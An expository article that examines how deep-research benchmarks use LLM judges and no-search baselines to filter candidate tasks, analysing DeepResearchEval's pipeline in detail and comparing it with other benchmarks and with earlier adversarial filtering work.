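# Using language models to select benchmark tasks: LLM judges, no-search baselines and their biases

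## Why benchmark builders filter tasks with models

A deep-research system is a language model that uses a search engine to work on one question over many steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such systems to three actions: search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets; fetch, which returns the content of one page; and stop. The system alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes its answer from what it has gathered. OpenAI and Google both offer such systems, which usually produce a long report with citations.

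A benchmark for these systems is a set of tasks and a method of scoring the answers. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep search, where the answer is a single fact that is hard to find but easy to check, from deep research, where the answer is an open-ended report and many different reports could be good. The term deep-research task covers requests of either kind that require many web searches and combining several sources. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 100 report-writing tasks across 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, collected from PhDs and senior practitioners.

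### Why models write the tasks

Writing such tasks by hand is slow. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria for marking the answers, or roughly 28 hours a prompt. The 80 tasks in *ProfBench* (2025), which also require professional knowledge, took annotators around 10 to 20 hours each, and no annotator could contribute more than five tasks.

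*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes expert-written benchmarks as costly, shaped by the backgrounds of whoever wrote the tasks, and difficult to update. Outdated tasks are a bigger problem for search than for most subjects. When a task is to find the latest figures on some market, the stored answer falls out of date, and the next generation of models will have the old figures in its training text.

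A language model can write hundreds of candidate tasks in any field, and can write a new set next month. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* used GPT-5.5 for every role in building its 500 tasks, which began as simple factual questions and were made harder over an average of 14 rounds. The labour then moves to selection, because some of what a model writes will be simple lookups in elaborate wording, and some will ask for things that any recent model can answer from memory. If experts have to read every candidate, the builder loses much of the labour saved, so builders tend to use models for selection as well.

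Models do some of this sorting even when people write the tasks. To learn what users want researched, Du and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 read 96,147 real queries to a chatbot and keep those that matched their definition of deep research. It kept 44,019, a little under half. The team used the spread of topics among those queries to set how many tasks experts would write in each field.

### One task through three filters

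An LLM judge is a language model that rates or classifies a task or an answer in place of a person. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Wang and colleagues use the phrase for the knowledge that a search benchmark should not reward. The no-search baseline is a model's answer to a task when it has no search or other tools, and closed-book accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly without these tools.

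Suppose a model has written the following task. *Tallinn, Dunkirk and Luxembourg have made public transport free for their residents. Compare what happened to ridership, car traffic and operating costs in each, with figures up to the end of last year, and advise a town of 90,000 people that is considering the same step.*

The cheapest check to run is a qualification filter. An LLM judge receives the text of the task and a list of criteria, such as whether it needs recent information, several sources or more than one step of analysis. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with a confidence score that the builder compares with a threshold. The transport task would very likely pass, since it names three places, requires last year's figures and ends in a recommendation. But the judge sees only the wording, and does not check whether anyone has published those figures or whether one well-known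 review already contains the whole comparison. The judge may also approve tasks simply because they were written to match its criteria. A model told to write tasks that need recent data and several sources will produce wording that satisfies a judge applying the same criteria, whether or not the tasks really need them.

A search-necessity filter tests whether a task needs search, so the builder doesn't have to guess. The filter model (the model whose attempts or verdicts decide which tasks stay) writes the best answer it can with its tools switched off. On the transport task, it could probably recount when each place dropped its fares and summarise the early studies, but it would have to omit last year's figures or invent them. A grader then scores this no-search baseline, and the builder discards the task if the score is high.

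For a difficulty filter, the builder gives the model its tools back and discards any task it then solves as too easy to separate strong systems from weak ones. The full comparison might pass both filters. A request for last year's ridership in Tallinn alone would probably pass the search-necessity filter, because the number is too recent for most models to have learned, but fail the difficulty filter, because one lookup finds it.

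Failed attempts are harder to interpret than successful ones. If a model with search cannot complete the transport comparison, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible because one of the three operators never published its costs. Failure without search is also ambiguous. If a logic puzzle is too hard for a model with or without search, it passes a search-necessity filter even though searching doesn't help solve it.

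### Grading with and without a reference answer

Both filters that rely on an attempt need a way to grade it. For a short-answer version of the same task, such as *in which of the three places did residents make the most trips per head last year?*, the builder stores a reference answer, and a program or an LLM judge only has to compare the attempt with it. If the reference answer is wrong (a label error), a correct attempt counts as a failure. The comparison also ignores how the model reached its answer. With three candidates, a model that guesses at random will match the reference one time in three. When it does, the filter will discard a question that required a lookup.

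The report version has no such key. Du and colleagues consider it almost impossible to establish a definitive ground truth for a complex research query. Without one, a judge has to assess a report's accuracy and depth from the report alone, and if the judge also has no search, it can check last year's ridership only against its parametric knowledge. In preliminary experiments, the team found that models scoring reports in isolation tended to give uniformly high marks. They therefore gave the judge a second, high-quality report on the same task, had it score both on the same criteria, and divided the target report's score by the sum of the two, so that 0.5 means parity with the reference.

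They aimed to rank finished systems, so the leniency they noticed may not fully carry over to filtering tasks. If it does, the judge would give a good mark to the fluent, partly invented no-search report on free transport, and the builder would wrongly discard the task as not needing search.

A middle option is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the task (such as "the report gives operating costs for all three places"), and have it mark each one separately. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion and used a model only for the marking. They object that benchmarks risk circularity when language models write both the rubrics and the reference reports. The reference reports in *DeepResearch Bench* came from the April 2025 version of Google's deep-research product.

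### Wrong verdicts and construct validity

Any filter will sometimes keep a task that fails the criterion and sometimes discard one that meets it. The transport comparison would be wrongly kept if a review that most models can recall already contained everything the task asks for, but the filter model recalled it poorly. The lucky guess and the lenient judge are cases where the filter wrongly discards a task. An auditor can find wrongly kept tasks by testing the published benchmark, but can't count the wrongly discarded ones from that set alone.

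Wrongly kept and wrongly discarded tasks both affect construct validity, which *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) defines as whether a benchmark measures the capability that people claim it measures. A high score on a deep-research benchmark is supposed to mean that a system is good at finding and combining evidence. When tasks are wrongly kept, part of the score comes from memory instead. Wrongly discarding tasks distorts the mix. If a judge removes every task on which a model can write a plausible summary unaided, the remaining tasks will lean towards obscure numbers and very recent events, and the benchmark will mostly measure skill at finding those.

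### History: hidden inputs and adversarial filtering, 2018 to 2020

Partial-input baselines, which test a task by withholding part of its input, predate search agents. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, right, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. It could do this because the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same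 on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label score on six. Some reading comprehension datasets had a similar weakness. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models that saw the passage without the proper question exceeded 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in a set called bAbI, while on the dataset SQuAD performance fell sharply when either part was missing.

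Builders soon began running the test while constructing their datasets. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice dataset in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a video caption. Its builders had a language model generate 1,023 wrong endings per caption. They trained classifiers of writing style on one part of the data, replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted in the rest with endings that fooled them, and repeated the cycle until the classifiers were close to chance. They called this adversarial filtering. People then scored 88% and the models of the day under 60%, but *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the newer language model BERT soon passed 86%, and that it still reached 74.8% with the caption hidden. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues filtered again with BERT as the adversary and brought its score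 down to 47.3%, against 95.6% for people. HellaSwag has also become less effective against newer models. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text or replaced it with filler, about 68% of these models' predictions did not change.

A lighter variant, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019). It only deletes examples and writes no new wrong answers, which makes it the closest ancestor of today's filters. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes how AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of a dataset, scores each example by how often the classifiers that did not train on it get it right, deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process. After filtering, accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that deletion can create new clues. For example, removing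 every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes "no" a sign that the answer is something other than contradiction. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the ranking of models on a filtered set can depend heavily on which model did the filtering.

### The shared reasoning

Partial-input baselines and no-search baselines rest on the same argument. If a system can do a task without the input the task supposedly requires, its success does not show that it used that input. In the 2018 baselines the withheld input was a premise or a passage, and for a deep-research task it is the web.

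The classifiers of 2018 exploited quirks of wording, whereas a current model without search mostly draws on what it has learned about the world. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, describe an intermediate case, in which a system can often answer comprehension questions from world knowledge without the passage. Poliak and colleagues allowed that background knowledge might be a legitimate part of understanding language, unlike statistical accidents in a dataset. Likewise, a model that recalls Tallinn's early ridership figures isn't cheating, but the question is useless as a test of search. Quirks of wording also persist in text written by models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on inference data from language models, and classifiers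 trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. The models seem to share some of these quirks, which is a reason for caution when one model writes the tasks and another screens them.

A successful baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the older caution that this does not show that models use it. A system with search may well look up a figure that it could have recalled. A failed baseline shows even less, because it does not rule out other shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could then do no better than chance, while one that saw both sentences could read the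 answer from the premise. They found a milder case in the real data. Adding the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. Similarly, a failed no-search attempt at the transport task shows only that one model could not write a good report from memory. A system with search might still earn most of its marks on that task from history that every model can already recall.

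## A complete pipeline, step by step: DeepResearchEval

Wang and colleagues built DeepResearchEval with both a qualification filter and a search-necessity filter. Their appendix includes all the construction prompts, so a reader can follow a task from its invention to the final set. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini does all the construction work on its default settings. It invents people who might want research done, writes their tasks, judges the tasks, attempts them without search and grades the attempts. Human experts review only the tasks that remain after these steps.

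Ten domains, with five invented people each and four tasks per person, give 200 candidate tasks. The two filters remove 45, and the team picks 100 of the remaining 155 using the experts' rankings. Everything before the expert review takes at most about 660 calls to a cheap model: 10 to invent the people, 50 to write the tasks, 200 for the first filter and up to 400 for the second, which needs one call to attempt each task and another to grade the attempt. These calls cost very little compared with the hours of human work that Sharma and colleagues put into their benchmark.

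### From ten domains to 200 candidates

The domains include transportation, politics, health, history and sports. For each domain, the model invents five personas, which are fictional users with a name, a role, an affiliation and a background of 100 to 150 words. Some are specialists, and others are students, hobbyists or ordinary employees. Wang and colleagues expect tasks written for a particular person to be more realistic and varied than tasks written without a persona.

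The model then writes four tasks of 10 to 50 words for each persona. Each task must require at least two rounds of search, draw on several kinds of credible source and end in clear deliverables. The team wants 70% of the tasks to have an explicit time limit, such as "from January 2024 to August 2025", and encourages topical subjects, controversies, comparisons between countries and forecasts. For each task, the model also fills in a key_challenges field with the main difficulties and the reason the task needs deep search.

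The prompt includes four sample tasks. One is to look up the top universities in five subjects, compare their places in two other rankings and find each one's application deadline and fee, which nobody could do reliably from memory. Another is to describe the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. People have written about Buffett and Munger for decades, so a recent model could probably describe both of their philosophies well without searching. At least one of the team's own sample tasks might well fail their search-necessity filter.

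One task in the final set is for Ethan Kim, a fictional engineer at a startup that makes sensor gateways for factories. Kim wants to know how American and European controls on semiconductor exports between January 2024 and August 2025, along with China's countermeasures, affected supply chains, prices and vendor concentration for industrial internet-connected hardware. The answer must include quantitative scenarios, a ranking of vendors by risk and a plan for reducing that risk.

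### The qualification filter

The LLM judge reads a candidate task along with the persona's background and the key_challenges note. It applies four criteria:

- The task requires up-to-date information that knowledge from before 2023 could not supply accurately.
- It requires combining and cross-checking several credible sources.
- It requires a deep investigation from several angles.
- Its complexity suits the persona, which means advanced analysis for an expert and, for anyone else, a realistic need that goes beyond casual searching.

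The judge returns a true-or-false verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a written rationale. Wang and colleagues keep only tasks with a confidence above 0.7. Presumably the verdict must also be "true", since the judge could give a score of 0.9 to a verdict that a task does not need research.

The team does not publish verdicts on individual tasks, but Kim's task probably passed because it covers a period up to August 2025, combines trade law with component prices, and asks for a vendor ranking that an engineer could reasonably want. The judge's input also included the key_challenges note.

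That note is the most questionable part of the design. GPT-5-mini wrote it to explain why the task calls for deep search, so the judge decides whether it does after seeing an argument for keeping the task and none for discarding it. The judge's criteria also closely follow the instructions for writing tasks, so tasks may pass on their wording alone. All five of the judge's examples of sources (academic papers, industry reports, news, policy documents and statistics) appear in the writing prompt. Both features probably make the filter lenient, but this is an inference from the prompts. DeepResearchEval does not report running the judge without the note, which would have measured part of the effect.

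Two of the criteria also fit the filter's purpose badly. The 2023 boundary is too early, because a task about the events of 2023 meets the first criterion even though GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, was surely trained on a good deal of text about that year. The search-necessity filter may catch such a task later. The persona criterion could reject good tasks. If the model happened to assign a demanding task to a hobbyist, the task could fail for being too advanced, even though it would test a research system well. Some of the 45 discarded tasks may be of this kind.

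### The search-necessity filter

For each task that passes, GPT-5-mini writes a no-search baseline. It receives the persona's background and the task, this time without the key_challenges note, and must answer as completely as it can from its training alone. The team also instructs it to flag anything uncertain or possibly outdated, avoid making up data or dates, and acknowledge its knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends) where recent events matter. These instructions lower the risk that the grader accepts a confident but partly invented report. They also lead the model to point out gaps in its answers, and the grader can mark the answers down for those gaps.

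For Kim's task, such an answer would probably describe the earlier export controls and standard ways to spread purchases over several suppliers. It could outline scenarios and a plan in general terms, but it would need a caveat that it has little information about much of 2025.

A separate call to GPT-5-mini then grades the answer on accuracy, completeness, depth, timeliness, professionalism and structure. The output includes an overall quality label, a quality score between 0 and 1, and a true-or-false field named requires_search. Wang and colleagues discard a task when its baseline gets a high quality score. They do not give the cut-off or say whether the label and the requires_search field also affect the decision.

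This matters for answers of middling quality. If the grader gave Kim's baseline 0.5, a cut-off of 0.4 would remove the task and a cut-off of 0.75 would keep it. *MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from two months later that shares five authors with DeepResearchEval, has an explicit rule for the same three outputs. It keeps a task if the score is 0.75 or less, the label is not "high" and requires_search is true. This rule can keep a task even when the memory-only answer is fairly good. DeepResearchEval may have used a similar rule, but the later rule isn't evidence that it did.

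The paper also gives no separate count for each filter. The qualification stage could have removed all 45 tasks, in which case the baselines changed nothing, or the baselines could have removed most of them. *MiroEval* does give counts. A judge of research necessity cut its 152 candidates to 96, and the test against a no-search answer cut those to 50. Together the two steps removed two thirds of those candidates, whereas the two filters in DeepResearchEval removed less than a quarter. Filters of the same general design can therefore remove a much larger share of tasks, but the candidates and prompts differed, so the comparison cannot show which pair came closer to removing the right number.

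*MiroEval* also has a step that DeepResearchEval lacks. Before any judging, it runs a live web search for each candidate, which must return at least three results from two or more sites. This removed 28 of 180 candidates. The check is crude, because three pages on a subject may not contain the figures a task requires, but it would catch some impossible requests. DeepResearchEval has no step before the expert review that tests whether anyone has published the vendor and price data that Kim wants.

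### A grader without search or a reference answer

The grader can check accuracy only against its parametric knowledge, which here also produced the baseline. If GPT-5-mini has learned the wrong date for an export rule, it will write that date in the baseline and then fail to flag it when grading. The prompt's accuracy standard is also modest, requiring only that statements be reliable and free of obvious errors.

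Wang and colleagues handle accuracy differently when they score finished reports. They tell the judge of report quality to ignore factual correctness, and use an agent to check statements one by one, with up to 30 turns of searching and reading. The agent agreed with four experts on 73% of the 80 statements they labelled. The team could have run this agent on the no-search baselines too. They describe it as expensive, but they used it on 900 reports, and there were at most 200 baselines.

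If the grader missed errors, it would be too generous to the baselines, and the filter would wrongly discard tasks. Other parts of the prompt make the grader harsher. It reads the key_challenges note, which amounts to a list of difficulties to look for in the answer. It is also instructed to consider whether a better answer requires more searching, and more searching would improve almost any answer, including one that was already good enough.

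The sample output is a further problem. To show the grader what format to use, the team filled in the fields with an overall quality of "low", a quality score of 0.3, depth of 0.2, timeliness of 0.1, accuracy of 0.7 and requires_search as true. The team could have left these fields open, as it did in the qualification prompt, where the equivalent fields contain "true/false" or a range from 0 to 1. The text fields are also one-sided. They have room for concerns about accuracy, missing aspects, outdated content and the reasons why search is needed, but not for reasons why the baseline might be sufficient.

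A model that is unsure how to grade an answer may choose grades close to the sample values in its template. If that happens here, some good baselines get poor marks and the filter wrongly keeps their tasks. This too is an inference, since the paper contains no test of the template. A simple test would be to grade the same baselines twice more, once with no values filled in and once with "high" and 0.8 in the sample, and count how many verdicts change.

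The same team's work on report scoring suggests that the grader's strictness matters. When GPT-5 repeated the scoring done by their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven of the nine systems kept their rank, but the scores fell so far that GPT-5 gave the best system 5.29 out of 10, almost the same as Gemini had given the worst (5.25). A shift of that size can leave a ranking mostly unchanged, but it is more likely to affect a filter with a fixed cut-off, because a stricter grader puts more baselines below the cut-off and so keeps more tasks.

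DeepResearchEval used GPT-5 to guard against self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or that of its model family. It also found that the ranking was unchanged across three runs of the main judge. It reports neither check for the filters, where GPT-5-mini grades its own answers. GPT-5-mini is also the small version of GPT-5, and larger models tend to remember more. A task therefore passes the filters if a fairly small model judges its own answer inadequate, after a single attempt as far as the paper shows.

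### What the seven experts approved

Seven domain experts with PhDs independently reviewed the 155 surviving tasks, considering whether each needed several rounds of search, evidence from several sources and substantial analysis. Eighty percent of the tasks were approved by at least four experts, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reliably produces high-quality tasks.

These criteria largely repeat those of the qualification filter. They do not include whether a model could answer from memory, so the approvals support the search-necessity filter only indirectly. For *MiroEval*, three annotators judged separately whether each task in a sample was a legitimate deep-research task and whether an adequate answer required web search. By majority vote, 90% of the automatically generated tasks passed.

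The experts in DeepResearchEval also agreed less than the 80% suggests. On average, an expert approved about 70% of the tasks. If every expert had approved 70% of them at random, 87% of the tasks would have received four or more approvals, which is higher than the actual figure. The table compares the published votes with this random case.

| Approvals out of seven | Share of the 155 tasks | Share if each expert approved 70% at random |
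|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 15% | 23% |
| 5 | 26% | 32% |
| 6 | 30% | 25% |
| 7 | 9% | 8% |

The real votes are slightly more spread out, so the experts agreed somewhat on which tasks were better. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when all raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Calculated from the published shares, it is less than 0.05. The annotators of *MiroEval* reached 0.79 and 0.74 on their two questions for the generated tasks.

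The disagreement may have an innocent explanation. The filters may have already removed the obvious failures, leaving tasks so alike that the experts split on nearly all of them. Some experts may also have been stricter than others, which would hide some agreement about how the tasks rank. And because the tasks cover ten domains, the seven experts probably cast many of their votes outside their own fields. Whatever the reason, the majority vote doesn't separate the tasks cleanly, and a different panel of seven might have selected a rather different set.

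### Bounds on what the filters added

The experts reviewed only the tasks that survived, so their approval rate cannot by itself show what the filters contributed, but it does limit how many good tasks the original pool could have held. If a good task is one that at least four of the seven experts approved, or would have approved had they seen it, then about 124 of the 155 kept tasks were good. The original pool of 200 therefore had between about 124 good tasks (62%), if none of the 45 discarded tasks was good, and 169 (84.5%), if all of them were.

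The filters improved the set only if fewer than 160 of the original 200 tasks (80%) were good. Since 124 good tasks survived, that would mean fewer than 36 of the 45 discarded tasks were good. If exactly 36 were good, the filters did no better than deleting 45 tasks at random, and if more were, they made the set worse.

The filters probably helped, since even a slightly discerning judge should do better than random deletion, but it is unclear by how much. If 22 of the discarded tasks were good, the pool was 73% good and the filters added seven percentage points. If all the discarded tasks were unsuitable, the filters raised the share of good tasks from 62% to 80%, the largest improvement possible. Even then, they kept 31 of the pool's 76 unsuitable tasks, about four in ten.

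All of these figures depend on how many experts must approve a task for it to count as good. If the standard is five approvals, about 101 of the kept tasks were good, between 50% and 73% of the pool was good, and the filters helped only if fewer than about 29 of the discarded tasks were good. The same experts could have determined whether the filters helped for this pool by also rating the 45 discarded tasks, mixed in with the others and unlabeled. This would have added less than a third to their work.

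### The case for the pipeline

Wang and colleagues can reply that the approval rate is what matters to the benchmark's users. If GPT-5-mini already writes good tasks 80% of the time, the filters add little, but that doesn't make the benchmark worse. They also say they cut the tasks from 155 to 100 to reduce the amount of evaluation, not because of a fault in the pipeline. This is plausible, because running nine systems on all 155 tasks would have produced 1,395 long reports instead of 900.

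The tasks also separate the nine systems, which is useful in a benchmark. Average quality scores ranged from 5.25 to 8.51, and the order was nearly the same with a second judge. But the scores don't show that searching caused the differences, because all nine systems were deep-research products and none was compared with a system working from memory.

*MiroEval* provides further support. It has 35 automatically generated text tasks and 35 adapted from the patterns of real users' requests, and the same four systems led on both halves. Twelve of the 13 systems scored higher on the generated tasks, by up to 6.7 points out of 100, so those tasks were easier but produced much the same ranking. However, a person had picked the 35 generated tasks from the 50 that passed the filters, so this is evidence about filtering and human selection together.

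DeepResearchEval has a similar last step. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe the result as 100 tasks validated by domain experts, and as the basis for a "live" benchmark that they can keep refreshing with new tasks. About 101 of the 155 tasks had at least five approvals, so if the experts' rankings followed their votes, nearly all of the published 100 had five or more. A later batch would not be filtered this way unless experts reviewed it too. At the first run's rate, about one in five of its tasks would not get approval from a majority of the panel.

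## How other benchmarks screen out questions answerable from memory

When questions have short reference answers, a search-necessity filter can check a model's answers against them instead of relying on a judge's opinion of a fluent report, which was the weak point of DeepResearchEval. Builders of short-answer benchmarks have good reason to use such a filter, because *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models without tools could answer an average of 38.9% of the questions on four published search benchmarks within four attempts.

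The builder still has to choose which models try each question, how many times they try it, how many of them must succeed before the question is removed, and whether they may decline to answer. Teams that published their construction methods in 2025 and 2026 made very different choices.

### RECON: a vote among three models

For *RECON*, Arya (2026) wrote software that invents criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and asks questions about them. The benchmark tests memory over long texts, not search, but its filter works in the same way, with the case file withheld instead of the web. Three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer each question without the file, and Arya removes the question if at least two are right. This removed 190 of the 1,604 questions (11.8%) and left 1,414.

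The cases are fictional, so no model can have learned these answers in training. The models must have guessed them or worked them out from the question and from how such cases usually go. Arya calls these questions "priors-guessable". In a search benchmark, the same vote would catch both questions answered from memory and questions answered by good guesses, and the total would not separate them. RECON suggests that models can guess the answers to a tenth of the questions in a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions.

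RECON's prompts let a model abstain, and a wrong choice on a single-answer multiple-choice question loses 0.2 points. If the filter used the same prompts, an unsure model had some incentive to abstain. But the penalty is too small to deter a model that is trying to maximize its score from guessing. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a blind guess among four options gains 0.1 points on average, and the average gain falls to zero only when there are six options.

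The three votes are also not fully independent. Two of the models come from OpenAI and can outvote Gemini, and models from one family probably make many of the same guesses. The main evaluation also tests GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after Arya has removed some of the questions that are easiest for them. This should slightly lower their scores relative to models that had no vote, although GPT-5.1 still has the best overall score of any system that reads the ordinary case files.

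### Lucky guesses and the number of votes

If three models guess at random on questions with four options, a rule that removes a question when any of them is right will discard 58% of the questions. A two-out-of-three rule will discard 16%, and a unanimity rule under 2%. Requiring more models to be right discards fewer good questions because of lucky guesses, but it also keeps questions that only one model can answer from memory. The right threshold depends on how easy the answers are to guess.

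*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks which of two ways to continue a long engineering or research task is better, so a blind guess is right half the time. Four judges see the two options without the record of the task, and a question is removed if all four choose correctly. If the judges guessed at random, this rule would remove one question in 16, whereas removing every question that at least one judge got right would remove 15 in 16.

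The filter removed 1,080 of 1,809 questions, or 60%, which is more than luck can explain. Four judges who always agreed, but for reasons unrelated to the right answer, would still pick it only half the time. Many of the candidates must have given the answer away.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule, discarding a task if any model in a group without tools produces a complete and correct table. This removes almost no good tasks, because no model would get a whole table right by luck. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, and its reference answer has 533 rows.

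The test doesn't screen out tasks that a model can answer only partly from memory. A model that remembers 500 of the concerts fails the test, so the task stays, even though a system with search could fill in most of the table from memory. This doesn't affect the strictest score, which requires a perfect table, but Wong and colleagues also score individual items, and the remembered rows would count there.

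*HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer it correctly. For open-ended questions, a grader model scores each model's answer from 1 to 5, and the benchmark drops the question if both answers score above 3. As with DeepResearchEval, a slightly stricter grader could change which open-ended questions are kept.

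### Forced answers and human review

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, did not let their filter model abstain. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, contains deliberately ambiguous search questions that a good system should ask the user to clarify. For example, one question refers to a games studio's award-winning game, but the studio has two.

To test such a question, the team required an agent without tools to give its best guess and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The prompt forbade replies such as "I need to search". This brings out knowledge that a cautious model would withhold, whereas the DeepResearchEval prompt encouraged caution. It also leads to more lucky guesses, so people reviewed each question that the agent answered correctly.

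The first agent answers without searching. A second agent can make up to 25 search and page-reading calls but cannot ask the user anything. The main rule removes a question when both agents succeed, because it then requires neither search nor clarification. Of 314 candidates, 21 were removed under this rule and three more because the first agent could answer them from memory. The no-search attempt contributed to these 24 removals, under 8% of the candidates. Most of the other 54 removed questions contained a planted factual error detectable by common sense.

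A correct answer from memory was not normally enough to remove a question. Tao and colleagues explain that the agent saw the full question at once, including names that a tested system would see only step by step, so some successes came from the format of the test. They do not say how many questions the reviewers kept even though the agent had answered them from memory. That number would show how many good questions a fully automatic filter would have discarded.

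### Deciding whether an answer matches

Grading against a reference answer can allow for inexact matches. In DiscoBench, an LLM judge compares each answer with the reference and accepts different spellings and date formats. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) screens three older question sets with word-level F1, which takes less computation. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The paper removes a question if any answer given without tools scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

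Such a threshold can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the reference is *My Time at Sandrock* and the model answers *My Time at Portia*, a different game by the same studio, three of the four words match and the wrong answer scores 0.75. If the reference is "26 June 2013" and the model writes "2013/6/26", the correct answer scores 0. Short answers are the most prone to these errors because one or two shared words can decide the result.

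The same paper builds a separate question set for each model it tests, leaving out the questions that model can already answer. This suits a study of how a model uses retrieved text but would not suit a ranking, because each model's score would come from different questions. A benchmark needs one fixed set, so its builders have to rely on a few filter models and accept that other models will know some of the answers.

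### OfficeQA Pro and the ageing of a screen

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, consists of questions about the U.S. Treasury Bulletins, official reports that span nearly a century and contain more than 26 million numbers across 89,000 pages. The team used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to screen out questions that models could answer from memory, which left 246. It then removed the questions that both of its agents solved, which left 133.

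The second step, a difficulty filter, removed 46% of the questions. The removed questions may have required the documents as much as those that remained. The filter mainly lowers scores and leaves more room for progress.

*OfficeQA Pro* reports in a footnote that newer models answer from memory some of the questions that passed its memory screen, so the screen has already lost some of its effect. The loss is small so far, as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each get less than 5% right without documents or web access, which is at most six of the 133 questions.

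The newer models may have learned more of the bulletins, which are public, or the older models may have half known these answers and happened to fail when the team tested them. The memory screen used no Gemini models, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may also know things that the other two families never did. Running the two original filter models several more times on these questions would help separate these explanations. If they sometimes succeed, the screen made too few attempts, and if they never do, the newer models probably know more.

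*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from DeepResearchEval's, relies on recent facts instead of a no-search attempt. Every answer must rest on information that appeared after 1 January 2026. Such facts are scarce, so the clues may include older ones. A model without tools labels each older fact as popular or not, and the pipeline drops the popular ones. The label is only a guess about what other models know, and the model that makes it never tries to answer the question.

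Claude Opus 4.8 scores 46.2% on the finished set with tools and 9.0% without. Because no closed-book filter shaped the set, the 9.0% is a fair measure of what this model can answer unaided. If Claude had been used to filter the questions, its score without tools would have been close to zero by construction, and so uninformative. As new models train on text from 2026, they will be able to answer the questions from memory, so *EvoBrowseComp* has an automatic pipeline that lets the team replace old questions with new ones.

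### Filters that leave search switched on

Some pipelines filter only for difficulty. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a map of links among 7.6 million Wikipedia entries, choose obscure entries, and turn the links between them into questions that conceal their names. The team then drops the questions that a search agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 answers correctly across multiple trials.

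This filter will usually remove questions that the agent can answer from memory, because an agent with search can still use what it remembers. Unlike a no-search screen, it will also remove questions that the agent answered only by searching well, and the result doesn't distinguish the two groups. Since all the facts come from Wikipedia, a model with a better memory than DeepSeek-V3.2 might know some of the remaining answers. An earlier step addresses memory more directly by checking that a language model cannot infer the hidden entity of any single clue, but Zhao and colleagues give no removal counts for either step.

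A failed attempt with search is also ambiguous, as it was for the transport task. The LoHoSearch annotators could confirm a single correct answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the rest, they found no alternative but could not rule one out, so an agent marked wrong may have found a second valid answer. Whether an agent fails also depends on how many attempts it gets. On the finished benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 9.3% of the questions with one attempt and 38.3% with 16.

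Other teams try to separate hard questions from broken ones. In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had Claude write questions from Korean web pages. They first checked that a model given the whole source page could find the answer there. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried each question with search alone, and the question was kept only if both failed. Of 268 candidates, 100 were kept. At least one of the two models could solve 66 of the 168 rejected questions, and for most of the 168 the answer appeared directly in search results.

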